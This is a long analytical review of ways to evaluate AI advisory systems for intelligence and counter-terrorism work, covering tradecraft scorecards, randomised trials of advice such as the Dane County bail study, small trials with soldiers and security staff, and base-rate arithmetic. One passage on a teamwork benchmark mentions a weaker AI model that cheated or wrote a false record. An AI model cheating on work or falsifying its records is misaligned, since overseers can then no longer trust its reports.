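Another rater might well disagree with the ratings in the table. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) measured how much raters disagree about reports written by people. They recruited 15 raters who had marked university essays, trained them for two hours and gave them 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. The raters used a lightly adapted version of ODNI's guide, without the criterion on change.

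Agreement between single raters was poor, at 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.61, conventionally "good", for averages of three raters, and to 0.90 for averages of all 15. According to van Gelder, ODNI has two raters agree on a joint evaluation and a third check it. Raters following that procedure might be consistent enough, but a service should not rely on one officer's scorecard. Professional intelligence raters could do better than the essay markers, though real intelligence reports would also be harder to rate.

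The raters also complained of box-ticking. One said that the guide "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer had done it badly. This is a bigger problem when judging language models than when judging people, because an analyst who lists three alternatives has probably spent some time thinking about them, while a language model can produce three alternatives and a paragraph of caveats for any conclusion in seconds.

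Adding up the ratings is also a problem, because a system with the top rating on eight criteria and the lowest on logic would still score 33 out of 36. Van Gelder, who worked in the same research group as Marcoci, objects that sound logic should be a minimum requirement, not just another way to collect points. A service could instead set a minimum for each criterion that matters to it and ignore the total.

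It is harder to show that high ratings go with correct conclusions. Van Gelder reports that in another study by the group, ratings made with the guide broadly matched the group's own expert judgements. That is mildly reassuring, but it compares one set of opinions with another. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that tradecraft norms grew out of the common sense of prominent insiders, whose influence pre-empted systematic testing, and that current best practice could even be making analysis worse. They offer this as a hypothesis, but if they are right, a scorecard built on the same norms has the same weakness.

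### Two experiments with working officers

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested the MAST scorecard with security professionals. The team, mostly from Arizona State University, built two systems, each with one version designed to score high and another designed to score low. Homeland Security funded the work, and Sung and Blasch, who had both worked on MAST, helped design the study.

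In the first experiment, airport security officers compared the photo on an identity document with one supposedly taken at the checkpoint, and decided whether they showed the same person. The team recruited 152 officers at three US airports and excluded six for very slow responses or very low accuracy, which left 73 for each version of the system. Officers judged each pair themselves before they saw the system's advice. The low-scoring version only advised "same" or "different". The high-scoring version also gave a confidence percentage, warned of expired or altered documents, and had a page explaining the result and the training data.

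The team deliberately made the task difficult. At least 40 of the 80 pairs were hard to tell apart. The algorithm was right 95% of the time on ordinary test images but only about 56% of the time on a difficult set. Officers knew that it could be wrong, but not how often.

In the second experiment, Homeland Security intelligence analysts looked for a terrorist threat in news articles, some of them red herrings, about a fictional city called Vastopolis. They used a system called READIT, which grouped and summarised the articles. The high-scoring version also gave access to the original articles, a description of the system's data and methods, and more interactive charts. Each analyst had about an hour to write a 250-word report naming the type of terrorist activity and the group behind it. Two researchers marked the reports from 1 to 5 against the known answer. The team recruited 25 analysts,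 and 23 finished.

| | Face matching, high-scoring version | Face matching, low-scoring version | Threat report, high-scoring version | Threat report, low-scoring version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 73 | 11 | 12 |
| MAST total (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| MAST accuracy rating (1–4) | 2.82 | 2.42 | 3.18 | 1.92 |
| Trust, main questionnaire (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
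| Performance | 0.77 correct | 0.75 correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

Participants noticed the difference between the versions. The airport officers rated the high-scoring version better on all nine criteria, and the analysts did so by a statistically significant margin on six. But each question came with a description of the relevant features, and these descriptions probably widened the gap, because those for the low-scoring version often stated what was missing.

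The effect on performance was much less clear. The airport officers made about two more correct decisions per hundred with the high-scoring version, and took two seconds longer over each. The p-value for accuracy was 0.097, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the versions made no real difference. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true effect could range from half a percentage point worse to about 4.5 points better. A small benefit is quite possible, and could be worth having at an airport that checks thousands of people a day.

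The analysts wrote slightly worse reports with the high-scoring version, but the sample is too small to show that it hindered them. With a p-value of 0.505, chance alone would produce a gap this large about half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2.1 points worse to 1.1 points better, on a scale that spans only four points. The high-scoring version could therefore have helped a little, done nothing or done serious harm. A study would need about 200 analysts in each group to reliably detect a half-point difference when scores vary this much. Homeland Security analysts are hard to recruit, and the team could not reach even its own target.

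Salehi and colleagues suggest one way the extra features may have misled people. The high-scoring version of READIT showed topics as bubbles, with larger bubbles for topics that came up more often. In pilot tests, people without intelligence experience thought the larger bubbles were more important. But a plot that has gone unnoticed for five months may well be in a small bubble. The team explained the chart in a training video but did not check whether the analysts had understood it.

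Both systems are now old. READIT ran on BERT, an early language model that, unlike current assistants, could not discuss its answers with an analyst. Being able to question the system about a red herring might help an analyst do better, or might make the red herring more convincing.

### Trust is not accuracy

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and accuracy is how often the system is right. The airport experiment could measure trust separately from accuracy because both versions used the same face-matching algorithm. Officers still rated the high-scoring version as more accurate, and trusted it more on the main questionnaire. A second trust questionnaire showed no significant difference.

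MAST totals also rose with trust, accounting for 31% of the variation in trust among the airport officers and 58% among the analysts. Salehi and colleagues conclude that MAST can help designers build systems that people will trust. But the same people filled in both questionnaires in one sitting, and anyone who liked the system would tend to score it well on both, so MAST scores collected this way are close to a survey of users' opinions.

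More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. If better explanations make officers more willing to follow a system that is wrong on almost half of the difficult cases, the officers may accept more of its mistakes, a form of automation bias. Salehi and colleagues did not test whether participants' trust matched the system's performance, and they acknowledge that the link between MAST and warranted trust is an open question.

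Defenders of the scorecard can reply that it documents a system and does not predict performance. Salehi and colleagues similarly note that good analytical reports do not guarantee good decisions, which also depend on workload and the difficulty of the task. They value MAST partly as a way to record essential information about a system. That record could be useful long after a one-hour experiment, for instance when a public inquiry wants to know why a service closed a file but, like the Manchester inquiry, has to work with otherwise incomplete records.

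This is a good defence of keeping a scorecard, but it also limits what a service can conclude from one. Blasch and colleagues wrote that a new user who saw mostly high, certified ratings "could reasonably trust that the tool would meet their needs". If the scorecard does not predict performance, that claim goes too far. The user could trust that the supplier had documented the tool properly, but would still have to find out whether it works.

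### What British officials asked for

Britain has its own tradecraft standards, which grew out of a 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to uphold them when an assessment relies on "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning findings that come wholly or partly from machine learning. The study was done at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It covered only strategic decisions by ministers and senior officials, not operational ones, so it is more relevant to setting a national threat level than to ranking leads.

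Besides holding interviews and focus groups with 30 people, the researchers ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI findings about a threat to an election. The officials were much more sceptical of these findings than they would be of other intelligence, and wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. Some asked for details of how the developers had trained and tested the model, while others could not follow the technical discussion. One of them said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Extra documentation would have helped the officials who asked for details, but might have made things worse for those who were already lost.

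Hughes and colleagues therefore recommended a plain main assessment, with technical detail available on request. They wanted standard wording for AI-related uncertainty and guidance on when to tell readers that analysts had used AI. They also called for training for analysts and decision-makers, and for short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings. Their most ambitious proposal was a formal accreditation programme, under which AI systems would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and have their known biases recorded.

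Hughes and colleagues saw a risk in avoiding AI too. British standards require comprehensive coverage, and an analyst who ignores a useful tool may miss a pattern in material that nobody has time to read. But the analyst remains responsible for understanding the tool's limits. They proposed that analysts reduce the technical measurements to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combine the two into a single confidence rating that feeds into the final assessment. Someone has to test the system on cases first to get these figures, because even a careful reading of its explanations will not supply them.

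## The view that people and system should be tested together

Some evaluators want to measure how well officers and the system perform together, because an accurate system can leave an officer's decisions no better than before. She may ignore its good advice because earlier warnings wasted her time, or follow its bad advice because she is busy and the explanation sounds plausible. Neither a backtest nor a tradecraft scorecard would reveal this, since both measure only the system's output.

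*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which 110 people made decisions alone and then again with advice from one of five AI systems. Before the advice, every group's accuracy was between 53% and 57%. Four of the systems were 66% accurate, but their users' accuracy after the advice ranged from 67% to 78%, depending on the system. People did better when the system's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. The fifth system was only 55% accurate, but its users also reached 78%, presumably for the same reason. Each system had only 21 to 23 users, so the figures are rough. Still, ranking the five systems on accuracy alone would have put one of the two most useful last.

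The essay *ai evaluation with humans* similarly argues that testing whether AI could help someone design a bioweapon is in effect testing a person and an AI together, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. The same reasoning applies to benefits.

### Letting chance decide who sees the advice

A comparison of officers who use the system with officers who do not would be hard to interpret, because the keenest officers might adopt the system first or managers might reserve it for the hardest files. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proposes randomising, case by case, whether the decision-maker sees the system's advice. The system processes every case, and a person makes the decision whether or not the advice is shown.

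Their method uses four quantities, which for leads would be:

- **A**, the advice: 1 if the system recommends investigating, 0 if it recommends closing the lead.
- **Z**, the provision of the advice: 1 if the officer sees it, 0 if the service hides it.
- **D**, the decision: 1 if the officer investigates, 0 if she closes the lead.
- **Y(0)**, the outcome if the officer takes no action: 1 if an attack would follow, 0 if not.

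Closing a lead with Y(0) = 1 is a false negative, and investigating one with Y(0) = 0 is a false positive. But once officers have investigated someone, they may never learn what he would have done if they had left him alone. The service therefore cannot count its false positives, with or without the advice.

Randomisation offers a way round this. Because chance sorts the cases, the share of harmless ones should be the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. Officers either rightly close a harmless lead or wrongly investigate it. If officers who see the advice rightly close 20 more harmless leads per 1,000, they must also wrongly investigate 20 fewer. The total number of harmless leads cancels out, so nobody needs to know it:

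*change in errors = (threats missed with advice − threats missed without) − (harmless cases rightly closed with advice − harmless cases rightly closed without)*

Everything on the right-hand side comes from cases in which officers took no action. (Readers who check this against the version that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 will find two terms reversed in the sentence before the main theorem. The theorem itself is correct.)

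In this invented example, the advice helps:

| Per 1,000 cases | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats missed | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Harmless cases rightly left alone | 770 | 790 | +20 |
| Harmless cases wrongly investigated | Unknown | Unknown | −20 |
| All errors | Unknown | Unknown | −30 |

With the advice, errors fall by 30 per 1,000 cases, or 3 percentage points. The error rate falls from 16% to 13% if 900 of every 1,000 cases are harmless, and from 11% to 8% if 850 are. The service would know how much the advice helped but not how often its officers erred without it, because the figures in the table are compatible with any rate from 5% to 23%.

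The 3-point figure counts a missed attacker and a needless investigation equally, which no security service would accept. Ben-Michael and colleagues let evaluators weight the two errors differently. Suppose another system's advice led officers to miss 10 fewer threats per 1,000 cases but to investigate 40 more harmless people. The raw error rate would rise by 3 points, yet the advice would be worth having if a missed threat were more than four times as bad as a needless investigation. Someone has to decide how much worse a missed threat is, preferably before seeing the results.

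The method also defines a correct decision narrowly, based only on what would have happened without action, so investigating a man who then carries out his attack anyway counts as correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say a fuller definition would need stronger assumptions. The service must also find out what happened in the cases it left alone. If it closes the file of someone who quietly plans an attack and then gives up, it will probably record the case as harmless and rightly closed.

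### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation, and the same judge decided cases with and without it.

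| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision agreed with the tool | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Judge required cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The advice influenced the judge. Agreement between the judge and the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. Where the tool recommended release, the share required to pay cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. These changes almost cancelled out, so an evaluator who looked only at how often the judge required cash bail overall would have thought that the judge was ignoring the tool.

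Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise. An evaluator who looked only at agreement might still have judged the tool a success.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done by itself, although no court let it decide. Cases where the tool and the judge agreed don't affect the comparison. Where the tool recommended bail and the judge released the person, the outcome is on record. But where the judge required bail and the tool recommended release, no one knows what the person would have done if released. These made up 9.4% of the cases in which the judge did not see the tool's advice. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range for the difference between tool and judge, which is narrow when such cases are rare.

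By their account, the tool alone had a significantly higher error rate than the judge on two of the three outcomes, missed court dates and new violent crime. The result for violent crime is firmer. In a separate analysis of missed court dates, the judge was clearly ahead only if an unnecessary demand for bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the judge was ahead even if an unnecessary demand for bail counted as only 0.35 times as bad as a new crime. The tool's main problem was that it was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36% of all cases. Its extra false positives were especially common among non-white arrestees, which an overall error rate would not show.

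The 2025 version gives detailed results only for new crime. Seeing the advice made no significant difference there either, and the tool alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Meta's Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge when given the same information about each person, though a newer model might do better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule about when to show the advice. The best rule they found, showing it only for people with high scores on all three risks, would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point. The gain is small, but the idea is useful for a security service because advice that helps with one kind of lead may be a distraction with another. A randomised trial can identify the kinds of lead for which the advice should be switched off.

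These results are provisional. They use interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate the method. Bail is also easier to study than terrorism, because about a quarter of the people in the data went on to commit a new crime. Real terrorist threats are much rarer, so getting a large enough sample would be a serious problem.

### Adapting the design to leads

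A security service could randomise by case, showing the advice on some new leads and hiding it on others. It would first have to group linked leads. If two reports concern members of the same plot and an officer sees the advice on only one, she will probably apply it to both, so the second will no longer be a case without advice.

Officers also learn from the advice, and this problem is harder to remove. Someone who has seen the advice on 50 leads may judge the next one differently, even with the advice hidden. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that this did not happen in Dane County, and they kept only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible. An earlier analysis of the trial had found no sign of such an effect, though the test may have been too weak to detect one.

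*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, of which only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. It separates four effects that a trial might measure. The error rates below are invented and refer to officers in the sixth month of a trial.

| Effect | Comparison | Error rates | Result |
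|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Advice since month one, against no advice ever | 13% and 16% | 3 points better |
| Immediate | First advice in month six, against no advice ever | 11% and 16% | 5 points better |
| Habituation | Advice since month one, against first advice in month six | 13% and 11% | 2 points worse |
| Skilling | Advice withdrawn in month six, against no advice ever | 18% and 16% | 2 points worse |

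In this example the advice is still worth having after six months, but officers have begun to use it less well and would struggle if the system broke down. A trial that measured only the global effect would show the 3-point benefit but neither of these problems. The remedy might be regular training, or advice on fewer leads.

The same numbers show how randomising by case can mislead. Officers who see the advice on half their leads might end up halfway between the extremes, with an error rate of 12% when they see it and 17% when they do not. The trial would then show a benefit of 5 percentage points, when the real benefit of giving officers the advice on every lead is 3. The trial can also underestimate the benefit. If the advice teaches officers something useful, such as how to recognise a new kind of forged document, they will do better on leads without advice too.

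Randomising by officer avoids this bias, because some officers always see the advice and others never do. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose adding officers who start seeing the advice on different dates and officers who lose it on different dates. A trial with five measurement dates would then have ten schedules and need at least ten officers, and many more for a reliable result. They accept that when decision-makers are scarce, it may be better to compare only officers who always see the advice with officers who never do. Decision-makers would be scarce in many counter-terrorism units.

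Their method also assumes that officers do not influence one another. This is doubtful in a service where joint teams decide what to do about a suspect and colleagues discuss files over lunch. Randomising whole teams would help, but it would leave even fewer units to compare.

Suspects' reactions can also distort the comparison, because the calculation assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the officer's decision. In the bail trial, a judge could have broken this assumption by telling the arrested person what the tool had recommended. A border officer could break it by telling a traveller that "the computer flagged you", if the traveller then postpones an attack or warns his friends. Officers would have to keep the existence of the advice to themselves, and one suspect's treatment should not affect how another behaves. A gradual change, such as attackers learning to avoid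 a certain route, would affect both groups alike, so the comparison would still be fair for that period but might not hold a year later.

A randomised trial on live leads also means withholding some correct warnings, so it would need the same exception for serious warnings that a shadow run needs.

Simulated cases avoid the danger of testing on live ones. Evaluators write files with known answers, give them to officers with or without the system's advice, and count the missed threats and false alarms. They can include far more threats than a real workload would contain, and they can plant mistakes in the advice to see which officers notice. But officers may try harder in an exercise than in routine work, and they will expect threats if half the practice files contain one. Evaluators could sensibly start with simulated cases and move to live ones only if the advice seems to help.

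### Trials with soldiers and security staff

One of the closest experiments to intelligence work comes from the German military. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, recruited 30 soldiers on a master's course in intelligence and security studies and analysed results from 29. Of these, 14 were randomly assigned to use an analysis program with AI functions and 15 to use a version without them. The AI functions answered questions in full sentences with references, summarised articles, and labelled names and places. The group without AI had an ordinary keyword search.

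Both groups investigated the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, using the same 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third were distractions that contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". Participants had 25 minutes to answer factual and analytical questions and 5 minutes to judge how likely various claims were. Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, and their answers served as the answer key. They took almost four hours on average.

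The soldiers with AI scored over 6.5 points higher on 21 questions worth one to three points each. They did clearly better on short factual questions, such as how many people an event had affected, and somewhat better on those needing longer answers. On questions that required an argument, Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference. They conclude that the benefit shrinks as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. They may be right, but with groups of 14 and 15 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both groups also did worse towards the end as time ran out, which would have made any difference on the later questions harder to detect.

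This matters for threat assessment, because the difficult part of a file like Khuram Butt's is seldom a fact that someone could look up.

Overall, the soldiers who had AI also made probability judgements closer to the experts'. They were no more confident in those judgements than the soldiers without AI, and both groups were less confident than the experts. This is mildly reassuring, because quick answers from a machine might have made people overconfident.

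The AI search got two trick questions wrong because it always found a passage that seemed to answer the question. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The correct answer to both was "none". An officer who asked such a system what connected a suspect to a terrorist group could be given a connection even if the file contained none. An evaluator judging how well people and the system perform together would want to know how many users repeated the false answer and how many checked the reference.

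The answer key also has a limitation. Investigators can establish who fired a missile, but whether an analyst's interpretation of a disputed attack is correct may depend on which experts are asked, so scores on the interpretive questions partly measure agreement with the experts. Nitzl and colleagues also suggest that AI can save time, because the experts took four hours and the soldiers took 30 minutes. This is weak evidence, because the soldiers had to stop after 30 minutes whether or not they had finished.

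Cyber security staff are easier to recruit, and some of their work resembles sorting leads. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), 167 external security analysts each sorted a queue of 25 emails into malicious and harmless. The emails came from a collection of 93, 11 of them malicious, that expert graders had already classified. One group worked without any mention of AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts with brief reasons, in a queue ordered by those verdicts. The researchers added some errors to the verdicts because the agent made too few of its own to show how analysts would handle them.

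They also told the second group that the agent was right roughly 80% of the time when its verdict was "malicious" and 95% when it was "not malicious". They did this partly to reduce the effect of learning, because analysts who already know how accurate a system is have less to find out during the trial. A security service could do the same if it had reliable figures.

Analysts in this trial reviewed the whole queue, including the emails the agent judged harmless, so they had a chance to catch its false negatives. In normal use, the product closes those emails and analysts never see them. The result of such a trial would not apply to a service that let its system close leads automatically, because officers would have no chance to catch threats in the leads it closed.

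*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that suggests relevant background information to people investigating alerts about possible computer intrusions. Non-expert users classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time when the assistant made its suggestions once. They performed worse when they went back and forth with it, possibly because that demands more expertise. In a few cases, analysts accepted a suggestion and made a worse decision than they otherwise would have. Results can therefore depend on how people use the assistant, so a trial needs to have people use it the way the service intends to.

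Intelligence analysts have also taken part in randomised research, though not always on AI advice. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an experiment in which 32 analysts judged whether images were real or AI-generated. It tested training rather than advice, but it shows how to get more information from a small group by having each analyst work under more than one condition and so serve as their own comparison. The analysts made 2,544 judgements in total, which is not equivalent to testing 2,544 separate analysts, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. In a test of advice, this design would also bring back the problem of learning, because analysts would carry what they learned from the system in the first half into the second.

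*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested aircraft identification at the US Military Academy and among the public. It randomly varied whether the advice was right, so harmful reliance on wrong advice can be separated from harmful rejection of right advice. By contrast, the experiments with airport officers and Homeland Security analysts compared two versions of a system, which doesn't show whether officers should have the system at all.

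None of these trials measured decisions about real terrorism suspects, but they show that randomised tests with security staff are practical, at least for exercises lasting about an hour. They provide much less evidence about what happens after months of use, when an officer has seen the system make mistakes and formed her own opinion of it.

### Why a scripted teammate cannot stand in for an officer

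Officers' time is expensive, so a service might want to test its system on simulated colleagues instead. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, a benchmark of 240 tasks adapted from material such as aviation accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. Each task puts the model in a small team with other AI models and one teammate scripted to cause a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or failing to mention an important fact.

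The scripted teammate uses only prewritten lines. Other AI models label each message from the model being tested, for instance as complying or challenging, and the label determines which line comes next. Code then checks the final result. Every model also does each task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it can solve alone count towards its score. If it fails one of those tasks in the team, the cause is therefore probably poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability.

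The best of the 18 models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high reasoning effort, scored 82.2 out of 100. At their default settings, all the models scored 20 to 47 points lower when the teammate caused a problem than when it behaved well. In one type of task, the model took over work in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. The leading models' pass rate fell from 97% to 81% on these tasks. A system that inherits a misleading case file could have similar trouble.

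This is useful to know about a model, and the test is easy to repeat when a supplier releases a new version. A service could also write its own scripts. In one, a senior officer might insist on closing a file too early. In another, an officer might know something worrying about a suspect but not have written it down, as happened with Abedi, and the service could check whether the system prompts the officer for it.

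But a trial with officers measures the decisions they make with the system, which the benchmark can't do because no person uses it. The benchmark therefore can't show whether officers would misread a probability, grow tired of false alarms or notice that an explanation contradicts what an informant said last week. In the randomised design, evaluators want to know how the decision D changes when Z changes from 0 to 1. A scripted officer can't show this, because whoever wrote the script has already decided how she will respond to each kind of advice. If the script makes her accept the advice after two good arguments, the test will favour a system that supplies them, whether or not real officers would be persuaded.

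Replacing the script with a language model that plays the officer would make the conversation more varied, but evaluators would first need a trial with real officers to show that the model accepts and rejects advice the way officers do.

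## The view that such decisions cannot be validated

A trial with real officers still needs real threats, which are very rare. Sceptics argue that this shortage makes every kind of evaluation impossible. They say there are too few attackers to study for developers to build a reliable system, or for anyone to confirm that a system is reliable.

Jonas and Harper (2006) set out this argument in detail in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*. Jonas was an IBM engineer, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They objected to "predictive data mining", which means searching data on large numbers of people for patterns that might reveal who is planning an attack. They had no objection to using computers to trace a known suspect's contacts.

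### Too few attackers to learn from

Jonas and Harper compare terrorism with marketing and fraud. A shop can study its 1,000 best customers, buy data on their incomes and hobbies, and send advertisements to people who resemble them. Even then, more than 90% of the recipients typically don't buy anything, but each wasted letter costs only about a dollar. Companies looking for credit card fraud can learn from many thousands of known frauds a year. Major terrorist incidents happen once or twice every few years, and the attackers plan each one differently.

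Without known patterns, a service could look for anyone who behaves unusually. Jonas and Harper think this could be worse than searching at random, because terrorists could defeat it by acting as normally as possible.

Jonas and Harper also give a real example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched for people in America with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper count this as a failure because more than 99% of the people on the list had nothing to do with the attack.

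That objection seems too harsh. Hijackers were about 66,000 times as common on the list as in the US population, and the FBI could have checked 1,200 people. Jonas and Harper's other objection, that Asher chose his criteria with hindsight, is much stronger. The attackers and their methods were already known, so the list shows only that he could describe an attack that had already happened.

Two years later, a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, shared many of these doubts. In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the committee wrote that banks and phone companies often have "ground truth", meaning knowledge of what is actually true, but people tracking terrorists rarely do. It concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor desirable.

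The committee considered two substitutes for ground truth. Evaluators could plant records of invented terrorists in a large database and see whether a system finds them, but this tests the system against analysts' assumptions about how terrorists behave. They could also plant records of real terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, but this does not show whether the system would recognise an unprecedented attack. The committee regarded success on past cases as necessary but not sufficient to show that a system works.

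Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2006) published the argument that data mining involves no trade-off between privacy and security, because people lose privacy and gain no security. More recently, the campaign group Privacy International told an event at the UN Human Rights Council that risk models can turn ordinary people into suspects without solid grounds. Both claims are plausible for systems that screen whole populations, mainly because the base rate of terrorism is so low.

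### The base-rate arithmetic

Suppose a service screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats, with a test that is right 99% of the time on both threats and harmless people. The test flags 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless people. Of the 10,098 people flagged, about 1% are real threats.

A flagged person would almost certainly be harmless, but an officer who heard that the test was "99% accurate" might assume that the person was almost certainly dangerous. Most services also could not investigate everyone on the list, since it is more than three times as long as MI5's list of active subjects.

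For half of the flagged people to be real threats, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. The NSA reported a slightly lower rate for SKYNET, its phone-records model, but only at a setting that missed half of the known couriers.

Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, puts the number of new jihadist terrorists in Western countries at about three per 100 million people a year in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (2021). The Intercept (2017) described his example of police applying a profile to 25 million Muslims in the West, of whom 22 become terrorists in a given year. If the profile caught all 22 and was wrong about 1% of the others, police would also arrest 250,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in 11,000 of those arrested would be a terrorist.

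Sageman also says that the false positives are mostly people who openly sympathise with terrorists but never turn to violence unless state agents entrap them. If so, a service has to distinguish the few extremists who will attack from those who won't, and the two groups share most of the obvious warning signs.

### The reply from ranking

Defenders of advisory systems reply that the base rate is usually higher, because officers rarely have to search a million strangers and usually sort leads that somebody already considered worth reporting. Suppose a service has 3,000 leads, 30 of them real threats, and a system that finds 80% of the threats with a false-positive rate of 10%.

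| | Screening a population | Sorting leads |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Real threats | 100 | 30 |
| Base rate | 0.01% | 1% |
| Real threats flagged | 99 | 24 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 9,999 | 297 |
| Precision | 1.0% | 7.5% |

The system for sorting leads is much less accurate, but its list is more useful. It flags 321 leads, and 24 of them are real threats. If officers picked 321 leads at random, they would expect to find about three threats, so the system finds about 7.5 times as many. A false positive also does less harm here, as long as officers use the list only to decide which files to read first.

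Jonas and Harper allow for this reply, since they say that false positives make the results useless unless investigators can narrow the search to data already known to contain a high proportion of terrorist information. The National Research Council committee likewise thought that pattern searches were useful mainly for helping people decide where to use scarce investigators.

Jonas and Harper's own account of September 11 arguably supports ranking too. On 24 August 2001, US officials put two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, on a watchlist. The FBI assigned the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead. Because the lead was labelled "routine", he had 30 days to open a case. The attack came 18 days after the watchlisting. Jonas and Harper conclude that the FBI needed sharper focus, not prediction. But labelling the lead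 routine was a ranking decision, and a system that ranked it higher might have supplied some of that focus.

However, this reply depends on the 10% false-positive rate holding among people who already look suspicious. A system might do well on the general public by detecting contact with extremists, but fail on a queue in which almost everyone has such contacts. Officers may also feel safe ignoring the 2,679 leads the system doesn't flag, which include the six threats it misses.

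Chance is also a low standard. If experienced officers would put 20 real threats among their top 321 leads, the system adds only four over the officers, compared with 21 over chance. A service would need to test the system against its officers, which raises the problem of sample size.

### How many cases a trial would need

Suppose officers miss one attack per 10,000 cases without the system's advice and 0.5 with it. Halving the number of missed attacks would be an extraordinary success. To detect it in a randomised trial, evaluators would need roughly this many cases in each group:

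*cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of missed attacks, 0.0001 and 0.00005. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula gives about 470,000 cases in each group.

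If MI5 counted each of its roughly 43,000 active and closed subjects as one case a year, it would need about 22 years to reach 940,000 cases. By then officers would have missed about 47 attacks in the group without advice and 23 or 24 in the group with it, and no service could wait for some 70 missed attacks before deciding whether its software worked.

The sceptics are right, then, that a service is very unlikely to prove in a trial that a system prevents attacks. But the sample size needed depends on what evaluators measure. They would need only about 430 cases in each group to detect a fall from 10% to 5% in the rate of a more common error.

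Simulated cases with planted threats help for the same reason. Evaluators would need about 170 judgements of threat files in each group to distinguish officers who find 80% of the planted threats from officers who find two-thirds, and more if only a few officers made all the judgements. Such an exercise would be large but feasible. It would show whether the advice helps officers recognise the threats that evaluators thought to write, but not whether it prevents attacks.

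### Weapons, charges and other substitutes

Evaluators who want to use live cases can count an *intermediate outcome*, something that happens more often than an attack and might indicate one, such as weapons found or charges brought.

Officers find weapons only where they search. If a system's advice leads them to search twice as many homes, they will probably find more weapons, even if the system chose the homes at random. Counting finds per search corrects for this, but doesn't measure what they missed in the homes they didn't search. Weapons finds are also an imperfect measure of terrorist threat, because a gun may belong to an ordinary criminal, and the man who attacked pedestrians on Westminster Bridge used a car, which no search would have recorded as a weapon.

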